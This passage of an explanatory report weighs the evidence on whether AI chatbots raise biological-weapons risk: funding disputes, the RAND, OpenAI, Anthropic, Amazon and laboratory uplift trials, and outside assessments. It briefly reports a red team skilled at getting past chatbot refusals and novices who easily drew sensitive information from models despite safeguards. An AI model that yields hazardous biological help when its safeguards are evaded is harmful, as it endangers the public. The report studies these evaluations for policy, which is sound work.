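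1a3orn then examined the funding. Open Philanthropy had given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where several of the MIT researchers worked, and smaller sums to Helena and Sandbrink. 1a3orn offered two explanations. The foundation might have been sincerely curious but unlucky in funding studies that couldn't answer its question, or it might have wanted citations to support a policy it already favoured, and got them.

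The audit's best argument, which does not depend on the money, is that nothing in the chain of citations apart from Anthropic's unpublished work could have produced a reassuring answer. Students who spend an hour asking chatbots about pandemics will come back with alarming material whether or not chatbots make a difference. Heuer would have called that result undiagnostic unless someone also checked what the students could have found without chatbots.

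### The replies

Some of the people whose work was under attack replied beneath the post and answered part of it well. Their most important answer was that they had been writing about future models. The policy paper stated in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models had arguably not yet reached the point where free access does more harm than good.

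1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to this distinction, but quoted another sentence from the policy paper, which called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could be capable enough to bring about extreme risks. The paper declined to predict how risky the next models would be but advised governments to prepare for the worst, and a hurried reader would probably remember the advice.

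The papers did not call for a government ban on existing models either. The policy paper recommended that developers assess a model before releasing it, and withhold it if the risks outweighed the benefits. Gopal and colleagues proposed that developers who release a model's weights, or fail to protect them from theft, should be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set size. These developers would have to insure against it, as the owners of nuclear power plants do. Insurers would charge little for a model with no ability in biology. 1a3orn thought this amounted to a ban, and predicted that a similar rule in 1995 would have prevented 99.9 per cent of open-source software. 1a3orn's suspicion had some basis, because Gopal and colleagues also wrote that avoiding the spread of model weights "appears to be necessary".

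A co-author of the Gopal study conceded that an internet-only control group would have made it much more rigorous. The team had discussed including one and decided against it. The paper did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts.

The same author then gave the strongest reason to worry anyway, which is that people use chatbots as cheap experts as well as to look up facts. They ask them the questions that a newcomer to a laboratory would otherwise take to a senior student, so we can't conclude much from the facts already being in journals. The author challenged anyone who was sure that chatbots wouldn't help with biological weapons to bet that they would also have almost no effect on ordinary biological research over the next three to ten years. Someone who wouldn't take that bet ought to explain why weapons are different.

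This is a good challenge, and few people would take the bet today. But it has two weaknesses as an argument for restricting open models. First, a tool can speed up a trained scientist's work without enabling untrained people to do it, and the warnings were mostly about untrained people. Second, the questions a beginner asks in a laboratory are usually innocent, as 1a3orn pointed out, so a closed model with safeguards would answer most of them too.

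Others defended the funding. An employee of an organisation that Open Philanthropy supported said that, apart from one project, they had never known the foundation to ask for work on a particular subject. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute. A researcher there wrote the paper that 1a3orn cited for the opposite view, that knowledge is not the main obstacle. A SecureBio employee said that people in the field had seen evidence they thought too dangerous to publish, but accepted that anyone who misread that evidence would still be wrong.

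The audit was right about the evidence. One of the policy paper's own authors called the audit's criticism of the biological sources valid. But the audit did not prove "propaganda", because a foundation that sincerely feared open models would have funded the same people. A forecast about future models needs separate evidence, most obviously a series of controlled tests in which each new model gives beginners a bigger advantage than the last. In 2023 nobody outside the labs had even the first of these tests.

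### RAND's fifteen teams

In January 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study in which 45 people, in 15 teams of three, played attackers. The main comparison used 12 of the teams, three for each of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. Every team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

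Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues then multiplied each plan's biological score by its security score and took the square root. A plan with a 9 and a 1 would get 3, instead of the 5 that an ordinary average would give. The lower score makes sense because even excellent logistics are useless to an attacker who has nothing to spread.

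| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and chatbot A | Internet and chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, slightly worse than the four without. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 64 per cent of the time. None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to carry out.

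A study this small could easily have missed a real effect. The scores in the table give a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. There were only four internet-only teams, so one unusual team could also shift the result. The internet-only team in scenario 4, which scored lowest of the four, spent the first page of its plan arguing with the scenario's premise.

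Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Two extra teams that knew little about biology or chatbots came last and third from last, even though they had a chatbot. Another extra team, whose members were skilled at getting round a chatbot's refusals, had the highest score of all 15. But Mouton and colleagues traced its success to careful reading of scientific papers. Its score also didn't go through the judges' final round of discussion, which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

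Chatbot A refused many detailed questions and sent its users back to Google. The study therefore provides only limited evidence about open-weight models, where the fear is what a model will do after someone removes its safeguards.

### OpenAI's hundred volunteers

OpenAI published its own study the same month. According to Peppin and colleagues, it had 100 participants, 50 with doctorates in biology and 50 undergraduates, and compared those using the internet alone with those who also had GPT-4. The experts used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so refusals could not lower their scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant.

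These numbers were small too, with about 25 experts in each group if they were split evenly. Suppose that 20 per cent of experts could complete a task with the internet and 40 per cent with GPT-4. A comparison of groups this size would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. So "no significant uplift" meant that GPT-4 had not transformed anyone's abilities, but it could still have had a moderate effect.

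Both sides made too much of these results. ITIF fairly cited OpenAI's study to argue that the early warnings had been premature, but some of the reassurance went further. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted RAND as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but thought this might be an overstatement because the teams had only written plans. On the other side, Gopal and colleagues had said their findings echoed an earlier report on the same RAND project, whose full results later showed no significant effect.

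Worried readers could at least cite OpenAI's figures, since the averages for both experts and students went up. The increases were a reason to run a bigger trial with a better model. Researchers later ran one, but its results are about a different generation of AI.

### The review of December 2024

By the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues had found only four studies of this kind worth comparing. These were RAND's, OpenAI's, the MIT exercise and one by Anthropic, which reported a "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without saying how many people had taken part or whether the result was statistically significant. The review found no study that connected better information with success at the later stages of making a weapon. In January 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, had also concluded that language models did not significantly increase the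 risk.

The review is a little too reassuring in places. It says that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk, but RAND found a slight decrease, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the company's result was significant. Its conclusion that chatbots did not meaningfully add to the danger is also stronger than such small trials can support.

Both sides cited the same number. Gopal and colleagues warned that "as many as 30,000" researchers might have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus. Peppin and colleagues were reassured by an estimate that "only 30,000" people had the skills and materials. Both attributed the figure to Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist behind the two early exercises.

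The review ends by saying that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI adds to biological risks, so it doesn't support people who cite it as proof that the whole subject is hype. It also mentions an early sign of change, which is that OpenAI's tests of o1, a model it released in late 2024, found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI said o1 did not enable non-experts to make one.

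### Did policy run ahead of the evidence?

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, three months before the first controlled results. According to Mouton and colleagues, the order required companies with the most advanced systems to test whether people could use those systems to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the findings to the government. At the time, the public evidence that chatbots helped with biological weapons consisted of uncontrolled exercises, demonstrations such as Casagrande's, and a lab's summary of work that nobody else could check. The order was premature if justifying it required proof of a present danger.

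But the order mainly asked companies to measure the danger. It would be strange to demand proof before requiring tests, since tests are how anyone would get the proof. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used, so it was aimed at the future systems the researchers said they feared. Rather than restrict open-weight models, the order asked for a report on their risks and benefits. In July 2024, the Commerce Department agency that wrote the report found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring instead.

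The order's rule on biological design tools was harder to justify. It set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Peppin and colleagues objected that developers could easily avoid the definition by changing the mix of data, and that the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do. They were not asking the government to ignore design tools, which worried them more than general chatbots did.

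Some proposals at the time went much further beyond the evidence than the order did. For instance, unlimited liability for releasing a model's weights could have ended most open releases of large models on the basis of a forecast. Gopal and colleagues suggested that lawmakers might cap the liability, but they had no measurement of uplift that an insurer could have used to set a fair premium.

The order's main fault was that it made companies report their findings to the government but did not require either to publish them, so the public still depended on what the labs chose to disclose. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

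## What have trials and tests found since 2025?

Early studies of chatbots and biological weapons had few participants, who produced only written answers or plans. Since 2025 researchers have run larger studies, including a few in working laboratories. Language models now outscore specialists on written questions about laboratory work, and novices who use them give much better answers than novices who don't. But in the only large laboratory trial, people with AI finished the main series of tasks no more often than people with the internet alone.

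### Question tests

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test from questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question offers several statements, and a person or model scores a point only by choosing all the true ones and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, a figure Anthropic quotes in its system card for Claude Opus 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model beat 94 per cent of the experts, even in their own specialities.

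The virologists' average score of 22 per cent understates their knowledge, partly because they had to judge every statement in a question correctly to get credit. On a question with six statements, an expert who judges each one correctly 78 per cent of the time will get all six right only about 22 per cent of the time. A model that judges each one correctly 88 per cent of the time will score about 46 per cent, so an advantage of ten points per statement roughly doubles the score. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague, as most scientists do when an experiment fails.

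Anthropic considers the virology test "saturated" because even an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, beat the experts' average. The research institute Epoch AI uses the word for tests on which models approach a perfect score, and its *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the virology test as an exception to a general pattern of saturation. On either definition, most question tests have become too easy to distinguish a worrying model from a harmless one. A new version of the virology test came out in July 2026, but its scores also need careful interpretation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, covers only the 107 of 279 questions that need no images.

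Models have not improved on every kind of question. Anthropic also used 33 questions about biological weapons, written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte. Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of them, compared with 18 for two earlier Claude models. Anthropic had set 27 as the level for concern. It distrusts this result because people graded the answers by hand. Still, a model can get better at troubleshooting experiments without learning more about weapons.

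Tests that only put questions to a chatbot, including Tech Against Terrorism's exercise with 27 models, also leave out the person who would have to use the answers. They can show whether a chatbot answers or refuses, but not whether its answers give anyone an advantage over a search engine. Results may change with the wording of the question or the next update to the model.

### Novices at a computer

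Zhang and colleagues tested novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, using AI for some tasks and only the internet for others. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, attempted long computing tasks, some with AI and the rest without it.

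Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

This is good evidence of uplift in knowledge, though so few people answered the written questions that another group of ten might have scored noticeably higher or lower. A large effect is also to be expected, because a novice can raise her score by copying a model's correct answers. The models on their own often did better than the novices using them, so some participants would have scored higher by trusting the model more. In a laboratory, copying an answer is not enough, because somebody has to carry out the instructions.

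### Written attack plans

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used the internet, and other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group averaged 25 per cent, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63. Anthropic therefore put the uplift from Opus 4 at 2.53 times. Every participant still made mistakes that Anthropic classed as critical failures. The groups were small, and Anthropic gave the control and Opus 4 averages a margin of 13 points either way. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or higher than 6 times.

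Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times would add significant risk. But the control group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, and the trial could never have shown an uplift of 5 times. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged the result too close to that limit to rule out the danger.

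The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers, listed only Anthropic as having run a trial on people, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study in 2024. Amazon has since published a much larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), in which 527 participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, 139 of them biological. None of the participants had completed a relevant degree. Specialists who didn't know which plans involved AI graded each plan at least four times.

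Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased model and found no material uplift in biology, where it seemed to help least. It did help with radiological weapons, so Amazon changed the model and tested it again. Specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19 per cent of the biological plans made with AI, compared with 69 per cent of the chemical ones. They estimated that the biological plans made with AI had, on average, a few per cent chance of causing mass casualties.

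Amazon sells AI models, so it benefits from a reassuring result, though it also published the alarming one. It defined material uplift strictly. An improvement had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and equal to at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear both when people used AI to write a new plan and when they used it to revise an old one. A model that helped greatly with new plans but little with existing ones would have been recorded as providing no material uplift.

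Anthropic's result fell below its own threshold for concern, but the company considered it too close to dismiss, while Amazon required strong evidence before it would call an effect real. The two companies also used different models, participants and scoring methods. Their findings about what AI can do may therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest.

### Two laboratory pilots

Written plans can't show whether anyone could carry them out. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people try basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic reported in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it saw no uplift, but that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without AI. It suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts think. But the procedures were simple, so the test gave little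 idea of how the same people would manage harder work.

At Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded at their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the internet-only group's total as three, but the individual attempts it describes add up to two.

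Staff helped volunteers who got stuck, so the pilot didn't show what a novice can do alone. Its most useful findings came from watching the volunteers work. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could see and speak, kept telling them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The researchers had fewer such problems with o1, but its long answers slowed the volunteers down.

### 153 novices, eight weeks

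*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest physical trial so far, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77, chosen at random, had AI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Those with AI could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

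The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials and kept the steps separate so nobody could produce anything dangerous. Participants received a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. To complete the core series of tasks, they had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence, a difference that chance could easily produce. In their main analysis, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on any single task either. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 69 per cent succeeding with AI and 55 per cent without it. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner.

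Other results pointed towards a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. After seeing how few people had finished, they also combined the data from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with AI, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than two and a half times as likely). The model gave an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at least somewhat.

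The researchers had registered their main comparison before the trial started. The combined analysis came later and deserves less weight, because researchers can analyse the same data in many ways and may settle on one that shows an effect. The team also lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before they knew which samples came from which group.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped pay for the trial, along with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Kathleen Vogel, who has long argued that threat assessments neglect practical skill, was also on the board. Staff from several labs helped design and run the trial. But it was registered in advance, so the labs could hardly have withheld a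 result they disliked without anyone noticing.

### What the trial could have detected

Statisticians use a standard approximation to work out how many people a trial needs in order to detect a real effect:

People in each group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the part in square brackets would be about 0.176 and the squared difference about 0.0044, so each group would need roughly 320 people. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which lowers the requirement to about 250 per group, but their groups had 77 and 76 people.

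Based on practice runs, the researchers had expected 19 per cent of novices to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it, a gap that groups of 75 would have been large enough to detect. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey had predicted 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. All of them overestimated how many novices would finish and how much AI would help. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

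The result therefore can't show that the models of 2025 were safe, and because the main comparison slightly favoured the people without AI, it can't show that they were dangerous either. It does count against the prediction that chatbots would turn large numbers of beginners into competent virologists. If AI had raised the completion rate to 40 per cent, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did.

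In the combined analysis, AI multiplied the success rate for the core sequence by an estimated 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Among 1,000 similar novices in the same laboratory, that would mean 87 successes with AI and 66 without it, though the number with AI could range from 46 to 155.

These figures do not measure how many people could carry out an attack. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. But participants could not study at home, and a determined attacker might spend more than eight weeks.

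### Why good answers didn't become good experiments

The table sets the trials side by side, beginning with work at a computer and ending with work in a laboratory.

| Study | Participants | AI | Result with AI | Result with the internet only | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | 4.2 times as accurate | Baseline | Scale AI, SecureBio |
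| Anthropic, written plans | 8–10 per group | Claude Opus 4 | Average score of 63% | Average score of 25% | Anthropic |
| Gupta and colleagues, written biological plans | 139 | An unreleased model | No material uplift | Baseline | Amazon |
| Anthropic, basic laboratory work | 8 | A version of Claude | No uplift seen | Did surprisingly well | Anthropic |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 | o1 | 3 of 5 at first attempt | 1 of 5 at first attempt | Los Alamos |
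| Hong and colleagues, eight weeks of laboratory work | 153 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 5.2% finished the core sequence | 6.6% finished | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation |

The most informative comparison is between the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, because participants in both used models of the same generation. AI roughly quadrupled participants' accuracy on computer-based tasks in Zhang's study, but its effect on laboratory work in Hong's study was too small for the trial to detect.

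Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and that beginners couldn't tell. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Two-fifths of those with AI never gave a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a description. By the end, people with AI found it less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without it had become more confident that it would have helped them.

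Some of these obstacles may shrink if later models make fewer mistakes or users learn to ask better questions. But participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more practice with a chatbot might not be enough. Tacit knowledge seems to matter more for some tasks than for others. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard for people without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it.

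All these trials also tested beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist or a vet might recognise a wrong answer that a philosophy student would follow. A trial with such people could find more uplift, but it could also find less, because they would do better without AI too.

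### How the labs used the results

OpenAI's "High" capability threshold for biology applies to a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having reached that level. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) admits that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice such help and was taking a precautionary approach. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5. According to Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that nobody could say for sure whether ChatGPT agent gave novices this ability, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong safeguards.

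Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier. Its policy then required stricter protections, known as ASL-3, for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not yet established was far enough below it. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4, but said it might remove them if later evidence showed that the model didn't need them. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* gave the public a simpler message, the chief scientist's warning that the newest models might help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic. "Might" fairly summarized the company's position, but readers could easily take the warning as a finding.

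The system card shows how Anthropic distinguished Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, which it released under its ordinary protections. The table gives the main results from tests for which the company had set a threshold in advance.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written attack plans | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Low concern below 0.50; high concern above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
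| Second long virology task | The same | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Weapons questions | Concern from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Concern from the experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

Anthropic considered expert judgment as well as test scores in making its decision. Opus 4 scored in the zone of high concern on one long task but in the acceptable range in the planning trial. Sonnet 4 scored in the uncertain middle on both long tasks and above the threshold on the virology test, but Anthropic still cleared it. Deloitte specialists who questioned the models over three days thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process and Sonnet 4 did not, though both made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail.

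Epoch AI asked whether such tests supported the decision. The tests supported it as a precaution, since Opus 4 was clearly better than earlier models at several relevant tasks. They did not establish that a novice could use the model to make a weapon, and Anthropic didn't claim they did. But a company that weighs mixed results case by case can reach the conclusion it prefers, whether it wants to issue an impressive warning or release a model.

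### Is "cannot rule out" a fair standard?

Manufacturers are often expected to show that a product is safe before selling it, as drug companies must with new medicines. If a mistake could cause a pandemic, it makes sense to add safeguards before the evidence is complete, provided they cost much less than the harm they might prevent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for doing this with ChatGPT agent.

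Weak tests can't rule out much. With ten people in each group, the margin of error will usually be wide enough to include a serious danger. After the same small trial, one company could announce that it found no significant uplift and another that it can't exclude uplift. Both statements may be true, but the public would learn little about the model from either.

A lab's statement that it "cannot rule out" danger is therefore a better reason for safeguards than it is evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose a lab's tests would lead it to say this about 95 per cent of dangerous models and 80 per cent of harmless ones. A reader who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a model was dangerous should raise that estimate only to about 23 per cent after the lab's statement.

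Models could meet the standard in 2025, when Anthropic cleared Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but it has since become much harder to meet. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It said these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either, and called this a "zone of ambiguity". It also described the results of the large laboratory trial as ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such a study ends.

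Anthropic also conceded that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for action by other companies and governments. A company inventing a danger to win regulation would have little reason to write that. But the admission appeared in a post explaining why Anthropic was replacing some of its safety commitments with ones it considered more realistic, so the uncertainty was also useful to the company.

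A lab could make the standard easier to test by saying in advance how much uplift it would accept, then paying for a trial large enough to rule out a larger effect. If novices succeed 6.6 per cent of the time with or without AI, a trial with about 220 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a doubling. Such a trial would be nearly three times the size of the one in Cambridge, but still possible.

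Hong and colleagues came close to such a test for the models of 2025. The upper end of their range for a typical task was 2.62 times, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had called acceptable. But Anthropic's figure referred to the whole path to a weapon, and small gains at several steps can multiply. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by almost 2.9. As of autumn 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have measured what novices can do with a model released in 2026.

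## What do assessors outside the labs conclude?

Until somebody runs such a trial, people outside the labs have to judge the newest models from older experiments, written tests and whatever the companies disclose. Several organisations that don't sell AI have published assessments since 2025. They mostly agree that chatbots know a great deal of biology, but disagree about how much that knowledge helps someone without laboratory skills.

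### Chatbots, design tools and future systems

The most alarming judgement about chatbots came from a paper RAND published in June 2025, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, by Roger Brent and T. Greg McKelvey. They argued that existing safety tests understated the danger, and that testers were wrong to assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They cited a Norwegian extremist who made explosives for an attack in 2011 without formal training. They also questioned three models released in 2024 about a demanding virology task, and judged that all three could guide a person through it accurately.

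The paper had no human participants, so it couldn't show that a beginner could follow the instructions. The later trial with 153 novices came closer to testing the claim and found no clear benefit from AI. The Norwegian example is also weak, because making explosives is chemistry, and Danzig thought chemical weapons need much less hands-on skill than biological ones.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests some models before their release, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology experiment with AI as with the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues found a similar, fourfold gain in accuracy on computer-based tasks, but neither result measures laboratory skill.

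The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, was less sure than RAND. It said that general-purpose AI could give expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it was hard to tell how much material obstacles still held people back. It also noted that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices. This last point repeats the labs' own warnings, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

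The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, focused on biological design tools in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published in March 2025. President Biden had requested the study in his 2023 executive order on AI. The committee reviewed published research and found that these tools could already help design toxins and other fairly simple molecules. They had only a limited ability to modify a virus and couldn't design a new one from scratch, partly because nobody had the data needed to train them. People would also still have to make and test any design in a laboratory. The committee advised the government to watch for new data sets and abilities and to respond if they appeared.

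Part of this finding is now out of date. AI has designed the genomes of working viruses, though these infect only bacteria and are much simpler than most viruses that infect people. The committee's advice was sensible because it didn't depend on AI's 2025 limits lasting.

The international report expressed more concern about access to these tools. It cited an index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which rated 57 leading tools and found that 23 per cent had a high potential for misuse. More than 60 per cent of those were fully open. In another survey, of 375 tools, only 3 per cent had any safeguards. The misuse ratings are judgements of what a tool might do in the wrong hands, and nobody has measured whether the tools would help a real attacker. Still, these figures are a reason to worry about software that a law on frontier labs might not cover.

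Research has since turned to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In August 2026 a RAND team was exploring how agents might lower the expertise a person needs to make a biological weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). If agents start running design tools for users, assessing chatbots and design tools separately may miss some of the danger.

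The American government has also accepted that the danger could be real. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. It told federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and asked a government centre to evaluate the most capable models for such risks. Three officials signed the plan's introduction, including David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of fear-mongering three months later.

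These positions are consistent, since Sacks may think the danger is real but that Anthropic exaggerates it. The plan's main purpose was to speed up AI by removing regulation, so its authors had little reason to invent a danger that might justify more rules. But they didn't say how large the danger was or what evidence they had relied on.

### A forecast with numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tried to estimate the size of the danger in a study published in July 2025. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. It asked them to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

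The median expert put the annual chance at 0.3 per cent. The median rose to 1.5 per cent when the institute asked experts to suppose that an AI system matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4 per cent when they also assumed mandatory DNA synthesis screening and safeguards on closed models. Over ten years, these figures amount to chances of about 3, 14 and 4 per cent.

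Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done so by the time the study came out. When the experts forecast that the risk would be five times as high once AI matched the virologists, they probably imagined that a system with such a score would also be very useful in a laboratory. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the novice trial, and if the experts in this survey made the same mistake, their estimate of 1.5 per cent is too high for the models of 2025.

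"Human-caused" could cover a state's weapon or a laboratory accident, so the 0.3 per cent is not an estimate of terrorism alone. Superforecasters also earn that title on questions that are settled within months or a few years, and their record on those may be weak evidence of how well they judge an epidemic that has never happened.

The survey is more useful for comparing policies. The experts thought that screening and safeguards together would remove most of the added risk. A reader who suspects that their estimates are ten times too high might still accept that comparison if the experts exaggerated each one by about the same factor.

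### What the specialists disagree about

Al Mauroni, who has worked for decades on American policy against chemical and biological weapons, is among the bluntest sceptics. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, he grants for the sake of argument that a model without safeguards could collect everything published on dangerous agents. He thinks an angry loner with a high-school education would still buy a gun instead, because an attack with such an agent would require the loner to handle the material safely, avoid producing a harmless "pile of goo", carry it to a public place, release it, and tell nobody beforehand.

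He takes a list of five requirements from Leitenberg, whose critique of bioterrorism warnings he still considers pertinent. He accepts that AI might help with the middle three, which concern handling, growing and storing an organism. But he thinks the first and last, getting the right strain and spreading it effectively, remain big obstacles, and that people who warn about AI usually leave them out.

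Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist behind the early classroom exercise, disagrees with Mauroni about the facts. Long before ChatGPT, Esvelt warned that once scientists publicly identify a virus capable of causing a pandemic, many people with laboratory training could assemble it from synthetic DNA. An attacker then wouldn't need to obtain a strain, and much of the spread would happen through contagion. Mauroni's obstacles are therefore more convincing for anthrax, which doesn't normally pass between people, than for a pandemic virus, though his doubts about the loner's skill apply to both.

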